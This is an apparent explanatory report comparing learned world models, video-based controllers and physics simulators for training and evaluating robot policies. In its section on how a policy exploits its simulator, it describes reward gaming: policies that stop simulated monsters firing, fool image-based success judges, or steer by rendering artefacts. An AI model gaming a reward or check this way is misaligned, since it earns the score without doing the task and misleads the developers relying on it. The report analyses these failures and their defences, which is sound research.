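In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven learned simulators with a physics simulator as training environments for reinforcement learning. They first taught two tasks to π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, using 1,000 expert demonstrations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in one of the learned simulators, each of which they had adapted using 3,000 runs from the physics simulator RoboTwin 2.0. They tested each resulting policy in RoboTwin. The table gives success rates for one of the three kinds of reward they tried.

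| Where the policy practised | Clicking a bell | Adjusting a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (demonstrations only) | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| iVideoGPT, the weakest learned simulator | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| Ctrl-World | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| WoVR | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| RoboTwin itself | 87.3% | 78.9% |

Practice in a learned simulator gave better results than demonstrations alone in all 42 combinations of simulator, task and reward. On each task, the best learned simulator gave at least about two-thirds of the improvement that RoboTwin gave. Jin and colleagues ran each combination only once and reported its best result during training, so gains of one or two points could be due to chance.

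RoboTwin also had an advantage because the policy trained in it was tested in it too. The learned simulators were imitating RoboTwin from a few thousand runs and could hardly have done better than the original. A real robot would be a neutral test, but the team's trial on one left out the policy trained in RoboTwin. The robot had to reach for a bottle, grasp it and lift it, ten times with each policy. The policy trained only on demonstrations got 10% of the way through these stages on average, compared with 25% after training in WoVR and 30% after training in Ctrl-World. These scores measure partial progress, and all three are low.

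In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues trained policies on example runs generated by six video models, then tested them on a real robot at pouring water and wiping a table. In eight of the twelve combinations of model and task, the policy failed all ten attempts. The best policy, trained on runs from a model called Vidar, poured the water in four of ten attempts. Success in the physics simulator was only weakly associated with success on the robot.

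Wang and colleagues, who built the Interactive World Simulator, got much better results by keeping each task narrow. They compared policies that copied 100 demonstrations recorded in the simulator with policies that copied 100 recorded on the real robot. They used four real tasks, including routing a rope through clips, and one task in MuJoCo. These are the average scores for three of the policies they tried:

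| Policy | Generated demonstrations | Real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

The source of the demonstrations made almost no difference for the first two policies. Wang and colleagues describe the results overall as comparable, but π0.5 lost nearly 16 points. Each score on a real task comes from only ten runs, so some of that drop could be chance. However, π0.5 generally improved as the team replaced generated demonstrations with real ones, which suggests the generated ones lacked something useful to it.

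The two columns also don't show how much real data each policy required. Before recording demonstrations in the learned simulator, the team had to collect about 600 episodes of the real robot playing with the same objects, or 120,000 steps per task. The 100 real demonstrations came to about 10,000 steps on most tasks, at roughly 100 steps each. The policy that "saw no real demonstrations" therefore depended on about twelve times as much real robot time. This could still be worthwhile, because play needs no skill and the simulator can produce new demonstrations indefinitely.

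One of the team's experiments is close to a direct comparison between a physics engine and a learned copy of it. They trained a world model on 10,000 random episodes of a robot pushing a T-shaped block on a table in MuJoCo, then trained policies on demonstrations recorded in either MuJoCo or the world model. Over 100 test runs in MuJoCo, policies from the two sources did about equally well on this single-block task, whether they had learned from five demonstrations or a hundred.

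All of these learned simulators were trained on recordings of the machine they simulated. Comma's footage came from cars carrying its own cameras, and Wang and colleagues filmed the same robot arms, table and objects that they used in the tests. These results are good evidence that a policy can transfer from a learned simulator to a real machine, but much weaker evidence that the simulator could be trained on general video or game footage instead.

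### Physics simulators and real robots

The strongest recent result for a physics simulator is MolmoBot, from the Allen Institute for AI. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes how the institute made 1.7 million simulated demonstrations without anyone steering a robot. For each demonstration, a program picks one of more than 200,000 prepared indoor scenes, adds objects, and varies the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. A motion planner with access to the exact position of every object then tries grasps until one works. The program keeps some failed attempts and the retries that followed, so that a policy can learn to recover.

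A planner like this needs the numbers stored inside a physics simulator, such as the positions of objects. In the Interactive World Simulator, nobody can look up the position of the mug, so a person had to steer. If each of MolmoBot's demonstrations took a person one minute, the whole set would take about 28,000 hours.

The institute tested its policies on a robot arm in four real settings at two institutions. The task was to follow an instruction to pick up an object and put it in a given place. None of the policies had trained on real robot data. The institute compared them with a version of π0.5 that had trained on more than 10,000 hours of such data.

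| Policy | Robot data it learned from | Success in 120 real trials | Average success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | simulated | 79.2% | 64.1% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | simulated | 46.5% | 41.5% |
| π0.5 | real | 39.2% | 10.0% |

This contradicts the common belief that a policy trained in simulation always needs some real data at the end, but it doesn't show that simulated data is twice as good as real data. MolmoBot and MolmoBot-Pi0 were both trained in simulation and differ mainly in design, yet they are 33 points apart. MolmoBot-Pi0 beat π0.5 by only seven points, which could be chance in 120 trials. *MolmoB0T* attributes the performance gap to data. The best support for this is that MolmoBot-Pi0 did much better than π0, which has the same design but was trained on real data.

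"Trained entirely in simulation" also describes only the robot data, because MolmoBot is built on a vision-language model that had already learned from large numbers of images and from video. When the institute varied the number of object types in the simulated data from ten to 100, success at picking up real objects barely changed, and the policy did about as well on unfamiliar types as on familiar ones. According to *MolmoB0T*, this is probably because the pretrained model already recognised the unfamiliar types. So the policy owes some of its success to the kind of passive learning that De Witte recommends, although it learned its movements from a physics engine.

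Doors were harder. A MolmoBot policy that specialised in them opened 77.7% of the doors in simulation. On a real wheeled robot, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, though hardware faults interrupted some of the runs. *MolmoB0T* limits its claims to rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides, because these are what the engine can simulate accurately. Cloth, food and tasks that need sustained, delicate contact remain open problems.

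In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), Haoru Xue, Tairan He and colleagues trained a humanoid robot entirely in simulation to open doors. A teacher policy with access to the exact state of the simulated door first learned by trial and error. A second policy learned to copy the teacher using only camera images, then practised further on its own. On real doors of several types, with no further training, the second policy finished up to 31.7% faster than people controlling the same robot remotely. The task is a demanding test of simulated contact and balance because the robot has to walk, reach and pull at once. Nobody has published a comparable whole-body result from practice in generated video alone.

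Neither of these physics-based projects includes another person who reacts to the robot, so they do not test De Witte's best case, the crowded station. The learned simulators for robot arms do not test it either.

### How a policy exploits its simulator

Every simulator has errors, and a policy trained by trial and error can learn to exploit those that raise its score. This happened in Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 experiments, which McCormick and De Witte describe. In their shooting game, the player has to dodge fireballs, and the score is the number of steps it survives, up to 2,100. Inside the learned version of the game, their policy found a way of moving that made the monsters stop firing. It survived an average of 2,086 steps there but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random.

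They made the model's predictions more random so that the trick worked less reliably. The policy's score inside the model fell to 918 steps, but its score in the real game rose to 1,092. Adding still more randomness made the game inside the model too difficult, and the real score fell.

Picking the policy that scores best in a simulator tends to overstate its real performance, even if no policy has learned to exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose a developer has 100 policies that would all succeed 60% of the time on the real robot, and a simulator whose estimates are typically off by about five percentage points in either direction. The top-scoring policy will typically appear to succeed more than 72% of the time, but it will still succeed only 60% of the time on the real robot. A car that plans by generating several possible futures has the same problem, because the future that scores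 best will sometimes be the least accurate. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, Drive-WM, which generates several possible videos of the road ahead and follows the path whose video earns the highest reward.

RoboTwin determines whether a task succeeded by checking the positions of the robot and the bell. A generated video has no such positions, so Jin and colleagues used separate networks to judge success from the images. A policy can then also earn rewards without completing the task, by producing images that the judge wrongly classifies as success. The same learned simulators performed best with each of three quite different judges, which makes it less likely that one judge's quirks explain the results.

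Policies can exploit conventional simulators in the same way. According to Comma's release notes, its policies learned to cheat by using visual flaws in the hand-coded simulator. For example, if redrawing a frame from further left always smears one edge of the picture, a network can learn to steer by the smear, which doesn't appear on real roads. To stop this, Comma could write more rules for the simulator or restrict the information that the policy took from each picture, but both slowed its progress.

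Comma expects learned simulators to solve the problem because they become more accurate with more data and computation. It also argues that a policy won't exploit the simulator's errors as long as it is smaller than the simulator. The first point is reasonable, and the image quality of Comma's simulator did improve with both. The second is doubtful, because Ha and Schmidhuber's policy had about a thousand weights and still exploited the flaw in their model, which had about six million. A small network can't memorise a large one, but it can exploit a single simple mistake that recurs.

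Varying the simulation is a more dependable defence. MolmoBot's program changes the friction, lighting and camera positions from one demonstration to the next, so a behaviour that depends on one wrong value fails in most of them. Ha and Schmidhuber's extra randomness worked similarly. Occasional checks in the original environment also help, as they did for ObjMimic's robot arm, but when the model is of the real world, each check needs a real robot.

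Another approach is to change what the model learns to predict. In *World Modeling for Physical AI* (2026), Kashyap Chitta, who works on self-driving, favours models that predict compressed states, rewards and future value. Reinforcement learning can then shape the model while it is being trained, instead of using it as a finished simulator. This focuses the model's accuracy on what affects the task, but the model no longer produces the pictures that let a developer spot errors such as a monster that never fires.

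### Testing policies in a learned simulator

A developer can also use a learned simulator only to test policies. This is easier than training, because the policy doesn't change during the test and so can't adapt to the simulator's mistakes. It also saves labor, since someone has to reset the objects on the table after every real trial.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, ran the largest such check described here, with more than 1,600 real trials. The team trained Veo 2, a general video model, further on robot recordings so that it could generate what four cameras would show as a two-armed robot carried out a series of movements. They ran eight policies both in the model and on real robots, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each generated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

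The model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones, but its predictions were all too low. Correlation doesn't measure that kind of error. If three policies succeed 50%, 70% and 90% of the time and the model predicts 20%, 30% and 40%, the correlation is still 1.

For this reason the team also reported a measure of ranking errors. For each policy, it takes the largest real gap in success rate between that policy and any other policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all policies. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore adds little to the result. Suppose policies A, B and C really succeed 60%, 50% and 45% of the time, but the simulator ranks them A, C, B. A has no errors, while B and C each have a gap of five points, so the result is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05) ÷ 3, or about 0.03.

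The more impressive part of the study used scenes absent from the robot recordings. The team used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to a picture of the table, had Veo generate video from the edited picture, and then built the same scenes for real. The model correctly predicted that extra toys would harm the best policy's performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with real success and a ranking error of 0.06. These figures cover only a handful of conditions, but they support De Witte's fifth premise, since Veo could draw on general video for things the robot data lacked. Comparing policies on unfamiliar objects was harder because all of them did badly.

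Learned simulators don't all err in the same direction. Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of policy at several stages of training, from 20 starting positions for each task. Scores in their simulator correlated strongly with real-world scores but were slightly too high on three of the four tasks.

A model can easily learn to predict success too often. Robot recordings mostly show experts, so a network may learn that objects rise whenever a gripper closes nearby. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by recording random play, which includes many misses. Veo predicted success too rarely, which may have happened because objects blurred or shifted in the generated video and spoiled grasps that would have worked, though this is a guess.

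Physics simulators can also give misleading test results. In MolmoBot's table, the simulated tests ranked the three policies correctly, but π0.5's success rate in simulation was a quarter of its real one, probably because π0.5 had learned from real pictures and motion. Training on more types of object also raised success in simulation but not on the real robot, so a developer who relied on the simulated score would have spent money on variety that didn't help.

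A developer choosing which of several policies to try on the robot may need only their ranking. The delivery robot's owner also has to know whether it will bump into someone once a day or once a year, which can't be determined from a simulator whose estimates may be ten points too high or too low. Such a simulator can still be used to find particular faults. The Gemini Robotics Team generated scenes containing hazards such as knives, gave the robot ambiguous instructions, and watched the video for dangerous behaviour. They then reproduced some of this behaviour on real robots.

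## Video models turned into robot controllers

The delivery robot's maker could also skip the practice world and use pretraining transfer, training a video model a little further on recordings of the robot until it becomes the policy. This route depends on De Witte's sixth premise, that learning from video carries over to real machines. The way to test that premise is to measure how much robot data the video training saves.

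### Choosing an action by predicting its result

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) chooses actions by planning. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the network learned to predict compressed codes for the hidden parts instead of their pixels. They then trained a second network on 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. It predicts the code for the next picture from the code for the current picture and a movement of the arm.

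Suppose the arm has to take hold of a cup. The user supplies a photograph of the gripper around the cup, and the first network turns it into a code, z_goal. The program samples several hundred possible movements and scores each movement a by

E(a) = |P(z, a) − z_goal|,

where z is the code for the current picture, P(z, a) is the predicted code after the movement, and the bars measure how far apart the two codes are. It samples more movements near the best ones and repeats this for several rounds. The arm makes the movement with the lowest score, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

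Assran and colleagues tested this on arms in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to the training recordings. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. That is impressive after 62 hours of robot data, but the user also had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages, and choosing each movement took about 16 seconds. When the team planned with Nvidia's Cosmos, which generates video instead of predicting codes, choosing each movement took about four minutes.

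Yann LeCun's AMI Labs is developing this approach further. According to 科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), the lab's hierarchical model, H-JEPA, raised the success rate of planning in simulated mazes from 18% to 73%. On real robots, controllers with a different design now handle many more kinds of task than V-JEPA 2 did, and respond in a fraction of a second.

### Predicting frames and actions together

A world action model starts from a video model and learns to predict the coming frames and the robot's actions together. It does not search through candidate movements. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, an Nvidia system of this kind that starts from a 14-billion-weight version of Wan.

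Suppose somebody tells the robot to put the cup on a trolley. DreamZero receives the instruction, the camera frames so far and the robot's joint positions. It denoises the next stretch of video, as Wan does, together with the motor commands, so that the commands fit the movement in the predicted frames. The robot carries out the commands. The program then replaces the predicted frames in the network's memory with the frames the camera recorded, and the network predicts the next stretch.

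Replacing the predicted frames with real ones avoids one of the main weaknesses of learned simulators, because the controller has to be accurate only until the next real frame arrives rather than for a whole rollout.

Ye and colleagues write the joint prediction as a product:

P(video, actions | past) = P(video | past) × P(actions | past, video).

The second factor is an inverse dynamics model, which works out the actions from the frames. If the network has already learned from ordinary video how scenes change, it needs robot recordings mainly to learn how the robot's body looks when it moves and which commands produce that movement. A vision-language-action model has to learn more from robot data, because it learned mostly from still images and text. In the team's example, a robot using such a model can carry a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because the model has learned what she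 looks like, but cannot untie a shoelace unless its robot data included untying.

Nvidia's GR00T 2, announced on 9 November 2026, is also a world action model. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes it as built on Cosmos. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that a single network predicts both the frames and the actions. Nvidia trained it on about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of people using hand-held grippers, and 23,500 hours of people operating robots remotely.

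Robotera, a Chinese robot maker, added an extra stage of video training. In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that video models often fail to follow instructions about handling objects because developers train them to produce attractive clips. Adding an output for actions can also damage what the video network has learned.

Their system, VPP2, therefore learns in three stages. The team first trained Wan further on clips of people and robots handling things. Each clip shows one complete step of a task, with a caption that identifies the hand and the object. They then trained Wan to predict the next eight seconds for a robot. Finally, they added a smaller network that outputs actions, and at first allowed only small adjustments to Wan.

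To test the effect of the first stage, the team gave each model 50 pictures of robots and 50 of human hands, each with an instruction, and had an OpenAI model judge whether the generated clip followed it. Before the extra training, Wan succeeded in 4% of the robot clips and 32% of the human ones. Afterward, it succeeded in 90% and 80%. Wan had evidently learned something about hands from general video, but almost nothing about robots following instructions.

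1X, which makes humanoid robots, lists similar faults in *From Video to Action*: video from general models may not match the robot's camera view, may show movements its joints can't make, and may include impossible events such as objects jumping from place to place.

Runway's Praxis-1 has 27 billion weights and also predicts video and actions together. O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, reports that in a trial at the robot maker Noble Machines, the model learned from 30 minutes of examples to clear a pile of planks.

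| System | Robot data | Test on real robots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 62 hours | moving a cup or a box | 80% and 65% |
| DreamZero | about 500 hours | new tasks and new places | over twice the progress of vision-language-action models |
| VPP2 | most good public datasets, plus its own | ten kinds of task, with no training for them | 58.5%, against 40.0% for π0.5 |
| GR00T 2 | 23,500 hours | 50 new tasks | 40% with no demonstrations, 95% with five |
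| Praxis-1 | 30 minutes for this task | clearing a pile of planks | six successes in ten |

The rows use different robots, tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the systems. DreamZero's figure counts partial progress through a task. Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Docca also reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations. That 80% is the share of tasks with at least one success, and it is consistent with an average success rate of 40%.

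### What the comparisons isolate

DreamZero's lead over vision-language-action models could have several causes. It learned from video, has a different design, and has several times as many weights as a typical vision-language-action model.

Guo and colleagues trained π0.5 on the same data as VPP2, and it still finished 18.5 points behind. However, VPP2 is a much larger network and uses a separate language model to rewrite instructions in detail. They also trained Fast-WAM, another world action model built on a Wan network with 14 billion weights, on this data. It succeeded only 20.5% of the time, about half as often as π0.5. Using a video model therefore does not guarantee a better policy, and how developers train it matters at least as much.

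Yuan and colleagues (2026), who developed Fast-WAM, tested whether predicting video helps mainly during training or also while the robot acts. Fast-WAM learns to predict future frames in training but does not generate them when it controls the robot. It did about as well as versions that generated the frames first, while a version trained without video prediction did much worse. This is good evidence that learning to predict video improves a policy, whether or not the policy generates video when it runs. However, the tests mostly used familiar tasks. Generating frames may help more with unfamiliar ones, which would fit Fast-WAM's poor result against VPP2.

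*ZERITH V2.5* (2026) supports the same conclusion, because predictive training of the video model improved control when the demonstrations and the number of training updates stayed the same. Pai, Achenbach and colleagues report that their video-based policy, mimic-video, needs a tenth as much robot data as a comparable vision-language-action model.

NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes an experiment in which developers trained two robot policies from Cosmos 3 with the same recipe, robot data and compute. One started from the basic model and the other from a version that had also trained on actions from several fields. On RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks, the first succeeded 28.1% of the time and the second 36.8%. NVIDIA attributes the gain to the architecture, but the difference it describes is the earlier training on actions.

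The lower score is almost the same as π0.5's. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports results from 1,200 attempts per model: 46.2% for Praxis-1, 42.9% for FLUX 3 Action, 36.8% for Cosmos 3 Nano and 28.0% for π0.5. So Nvidia's video pretraining without the extra action data gave no visible lead over a vision-language-action model.

Runway pretrained networks on different amounts of video, taught each to control a robot, and measured how far from the target the robot placed objects. The error fell from about 18 centimetres with 10 hours of video to about 16 with 1,000 hours, according to *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports that, with 1,000 hours, the error was 16.1 centimetres for web video and 16.0 for video of remotely operated robots, a difference well within the margin of error.

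This is encouraging for De Witte, because web video is far easier to obtain. But a hundredfold increase in video removed only about two centimetres of error, and a robot that misses by 16 centimetres can't hand somebody a coffee cup. Runway concludes that the amount of general video a model can learn from is becoming the bottleneck. Judging by its curve, each further gain would take about ten times as much video.

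GR00T 2 provides stronger evidence about the effect of video quantity. 易 reports that in a controlled comparison on 72 real-robot tasks, average progress rose from 50% to 70% as Nvidia increased the amount of human video. The added video was footage of people, like the clips used to train DreamDojo, so the result is weak evidence about game clips or films, which rarely show hands doing the kind of work a robot would do.

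General-purpose models have overtaken the specialised ones in simulation. According to 易, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working through an agent framework, succeeded in 74.8% of RoboLab-120 attempts, far more than Praxis-1. On RoboDojo, a simulated test of two-armed robots, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, while Guo and colleagues report 32.26% for VPP2. Nvidia's developers combine the two kinds of model. In their test, a reasoning model planned how to assemble a toy and checked for dropped parts while GR00T 2 moved the arm. The pair assembled each of three toys correctly in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone.

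### Running the controller in real time

GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action, long enough for a commuter walking at 1.4 metres a second to cover 26 metres. World action models may have to generate video whenever they act, which also slows them down, though less severely.

DreamZero now produces actions about seven times a second, after changes that made it 38 times faster. Without them, each prediction would have taken more than five seconds. The team removed noise from the actions in fewer steps than from the video, stored results for earlier frames instead of recalculating them, divided the work among processors, and used less precise arithmetic.

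VPP2 reduces computation by predicting 17 small frames, each 416 by 240 pixels, in a single denoising step. The frames come to 1,950 tokens in Wan's format. By the earlier formula, one step takes about 29 trillion multiplications, or 0.06 seconds on an H100 at its top speed. The team measured 0.12 seconds, plus 0.1 seconds for the network that outputs the actions. At the measured speed, 50 denoising steps would take about six seconds.

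The resulting plan covers two seconds of movement, so the robot can compute the next plan while carrying out the current one. But the robot takes 0.22 seconds to respond to a new picture, and a person walking covers about 31 centimetres in that time. GR00T 2 Turbo, a lighter version that runs on a computer inside a humanoid, takes about 0.124 seconds, in which the person covers 17 centimetres. A faster, lower-level controller keeps the robot balanced.

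This compute is a running cost, because every robot with a world action model has to run a large video network for as long as it works. A policy trained in a simulator can be small, and its maker pays for the simulated training only once. Fast-WAM reduces the running cost by predicting video only in training, if its results hold up on unfamiliar tasks.

### Levine's case for real robot data

Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley, argues in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* that video and simulation are both poor substitutes for real-world robot data. He compares them to a spork, which combines a spoon and a fork but does neither job well. Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, which makes π0.5, so he has a stake in the argument, as de Witte does on the other side.

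Levine discusses simulation, human video and hand-held grippers as substitutes for real robot data. With each, a developer has to decide how the substitute corresponds to the robot, for example by choosing a range of friction values or matching human fingers to a gripper. Training on the substitute helps only with behaviour that the robot can perform, the substitute can show, and looks similar enough in both for the network to transfer it. Levine expects this overlap to shrink as networks improve, because a more capable network can more easily distinguish a human hand from a gripper and learn to act differently with each. Hiding the difference removes information the network could use. He accepts that substitutes can add knowledge, but only as a supplement to a large body of real robot data.

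Levine's argument about simulation fits badly with MolmoBot, which beat π0.5 on real objects without training on any real robot data. But those objects were rigid, so Levine could reply that the tasks fall where simulation and reality overlap.

Results from human video are mixed. DreamZero's progress on unfamiliar tasks rose by more than 42% in relative terms (from a score of 20% to about 28%, for example) after the team added 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or a different robot, without action records. GR00T 2 learned to fit and wet the paper in a laboratory funnel from human demonstrations alone, and succeeded 65% of the time. It also learned to assemble a toy truck from demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, with 60% success. These results are evidence that a capable network can transfer a skill from a hand to a gripper, but 易 notes that the robot still needs general recordings of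 its own movements first.

Small amounts of the right robot data still greatly improve performance. Five demonstrations of a new task, totaling less than three minutes of recording, raised GR00T 2's success rate from 40% to 95%. Nvidia has also kept collecting robot data while using video. GR00T 2 trained on about 47 times as many hours of robot data as DreamZero did. This is closer to Levine's approach of adding human video to a large base of robot data than to relying on video alone.

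Some of Levine's readers question whether remote operation is the real thing either. One pointed out that a robot trained this way learns to solve problems the way a person steering it would, which may not be the best way for the robot. Another argued that a human body is just another kind of body, and that footage of human hands may be better training data for a robot with fingers than recordings from a gripper.

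A direct test of Levine's claim would keep GR00T 2's 403,000 hours of human video and cut the 23,500 hours of robot data in steps to find where performance collapses. The comparison 易 reports varied the amount of video instead, so it shows that more video helps when robot data is plentiful, but not how little robot data is enough.

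## Systems that combine physics engines with learned models

A robot maker can use both learning from video and physics simulation in one system, although De Witte presents them as competing approaches. MolmoBot's developers used a physics engine to produce training movements and a network pretrained on images and video to recognise objects. Other developers have combined the two more deliberately. Each combination lowers some of the three costs of simulation (step cost, authoring cost and experience cost) and leaves the rest unchanged.

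### A fast copy of the physics engine

The network that copied Chrono saved so much computing partly because Chrono is slow on soft soil. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because it copies MuJoCo Warp, which is already fast. Al-Hafez and colleagues used this method, which comes from a group at UC Berkeley, to teach 40 movements to a simulated G1. *SuperMimic* taught one policy 129,514 recorded human movements, about 264 hours of motion.

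Training repeats three stages. The current policy controls 4,096 simulated robots in MuJoCo Warp, and the program stores what happens. A small network then learns from those records to predict the robot's next state, such as the positions and speeds of its parts, from its present state, its command and settings such as floor friction. Finally, the policy practises inside the network for 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds of movement. It learns to maximise

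J = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ³¹r₃₂ + γ³²V(s₃₂),

where each r is the reward for staying close to the recorded movement, γ is 0.99, and V is another network's estimate of the reward still to come after the last step. V matters because recovering from a push can take longer than 0.64 seconds. In simulation, a policy trained with V steadied itself within 2.4 seconds of pushes of up to 4 metres a second. Without V, the policy kept stumbling after a push of half a metre a second.

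The network ran more than 10 times as fast as MuJoCo Warp with 2,000 to 16,000 robots in parallel, and 62 times as fast with 64,000. The policy also needed fewer steps, because the program uses the network to calculate directly how to improve each command, as ObjMimic does. PPO needed about 64 times as many steps in the same network to reach the same reward.

After three hours of training on one H100, the policy failed on 25 of the 129,514 movements. SONIC, an earlier policy trained with PPO on 128 GPUs for a week, failed on 179. SONIC's training took about 21,500 GPU-hours, about 7,200 times as many. The comparison favors SuperMimic because an H100 can be up to 5.5 times as fast as SONIC's L40 cards, SONIC learned from 2.3 times as much motion, and the test used SuperMimic's definition of failure. Even after full correction for hardware and data, SONIC would still have used more than 500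 times as much compute.

A controlled test on the 40 movements supports the same conclusion. SuperMimic earned 82% of the maximum reward after 1.2 hours on one GPU. PPO in the physics simulator, with the same movements, reward and network sizes, reached 60% on one GPU and 72% on eight in 18 hours.

SuperMimic is strong evidence that a learned model can greatly reduce the computation needed for practice, but its model needs little computation because it describes one robot in a short list of numbers and leaves out the pictures. The network has three layers of 2,048 units, so one step takes roughly ten million multiplications, and a quarter of a second of movement takes about 125 million. By the earlier formula, Wan would need about 91 trillion to generate a quarter of a second of video, even with only four denoising steps.

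SuperMimic therefore lowers step cost and experience cost but not authoring cost, because somebody still has to build the robot in the physics engine and write the reward. Liao and colleagues discarded about 12,700 recordings, most because the person used an object, such as a staircase, ladder or chair, that was missing from the flat simulated floor. The network learns only from the engine, so it learns the engine's errors too. The team showed the policy performing a skipping jump, a side roll and two flips on a real G1, which is impressive but doesn't establish a success rate.

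### Simulated demonstrations for a video-based policy

A physics simulator can also produce the robot data that a video model needs to become a policy. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) starts with Cosmos Policy, a world action model built on one of Nvidia's video models. A motion planner generated about 800 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks without a human operator, with varied textures, lighting, camera positions and object placement. The team then ran the policy on a real arm without training it on any real demonstrations. For reference, they also tested Diffusion Policy, a smaller model trained on real demonstrations.

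| Training data for each task | Lift banana | Lift brick | Open drawer | Strawberry into bowl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 simulated demonstrations | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 14 of 40 |
| 50 real demonstrations | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 40 |
| 10 real demonstrations | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 40 |

The four-success lead over 50 real demonstrations could easily be chance. The researchers call this an early result and warn that it doesn't prove world action models are better than Diffusion Policy. They also didn't test how much video pretraining, the varied simulation, and predicting video and actions together each contributed to the success.

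Other results suggest that the video model may not be the most important component. In *AffordSim* (2026), the vision-language-action model π0.5 learned four other tasks only from simulation and succeeded in 25% of real-world trials. MolmoBot, also built on a vision-language model, reached 79%, but it learned from about 500 times as many simulated demonstrations as Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues used.

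They believed theirs was the first world action model to move from simulation to a real robot, but *DexWorldModel* (Deng, Liu and Jia, 2026) had reported better results two months earlier. Its model predicts compressed image features instead of pixels. On a real two-armed robot, it succeeded in 95% of attempts at pouring water (compared with 80% for a vision-language-action model trained in the same simulator), 90% at rearranging a table (80%), 80% at passing objects between hands (40%), and 65% at a task that involved opening a pan (35%). This is better evidence that predicting the future helps, though the two models may differ in other ways. Only the final training used entirely simulated data. Before that, the model had learned from public robot datasets that include real recordings.

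Deng and colleagues also showed why a simulator is useful even to a large pretrained model. In one experiment, training on a fixed set of 1,500 demonstrations used each one about 213 times. The same amount of training used at least 32,000 demonstrations when the simulator kept generating new ones and each was discarded after ten uses. The success rate at hanging a mug in simulation was 62% with the fixed set and 96% with the newly generated demonstrations.

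This combination reduces the amount of experience the policy needs, because the policy copies a planner instead of discovering each movement through millions of trials. Much of the authoring work remains, since each task needs a simulated scene and a planner that can solve it. Computing is also expensive. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues used 40 H100s for about 72 hours, which would cost roughly $8,600 at $3 per GPU-hour.

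Simulation can also be used to train the world model itself. In *SimForcing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded robot commands in a simulator that showed only the robot, and trained a video network on the results. They then trained a second network on real footage, penalising it when its frame-to-frame changes differed from the first network's. Comparing changes instead of whole pictures lets the second network learn the simulated motion without copying the simulator's appearance. A policy that started from the second network succeeded in 89.2% of attempts on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, compared with 82.6% for one that started from Wan. The second network was also trained on real robot footage, so simulation may account for only part of the gain.

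A little real data can correct a world model trained in simulation. *World Action Planner* (2026) trained a world model on limited simulated data, then on ten failed attempts by a real robot. A planner using the model then succeeded in 70% of trials on one real task and 60% on another.

### Rebuilding a real scene

Software reduces the work of authoring a simulation most when it builds the simulation from recordings of a real place. VDAWorld builds one by writing code from a single picture. On 21 July, World Labs' *Advancing Spatial Intelligence for Robotics* (2026) announced the acquisition of SceniX, a robotics company that builds simulations from scans and videos of the actual robot and objects.

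Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), of Columbia University and SceniX, give the most detailed account of the approach in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*. They first scan the table and robot with a phone. Software turns the scan into small coloured blobs, called Gaussian splats, that it can draw from any angle. They then film a person handling each object. The program represents the object as points joined by springs and adjusts the springs' stiffness until the simulated object moves like the filmed one. Finally, they correct the colours from the phone scan to match those from the robot's cameras.

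The same policies ran in the simulation and on a real arm, which had to pack a soft toy in a box, thread a rope through a clip and push a T-shaped block. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real success rates.

| Simulator | Soft toy | Rope | T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt scene | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without the colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without the fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
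| Isaac Lab | – | 0.237 | 0.649 |

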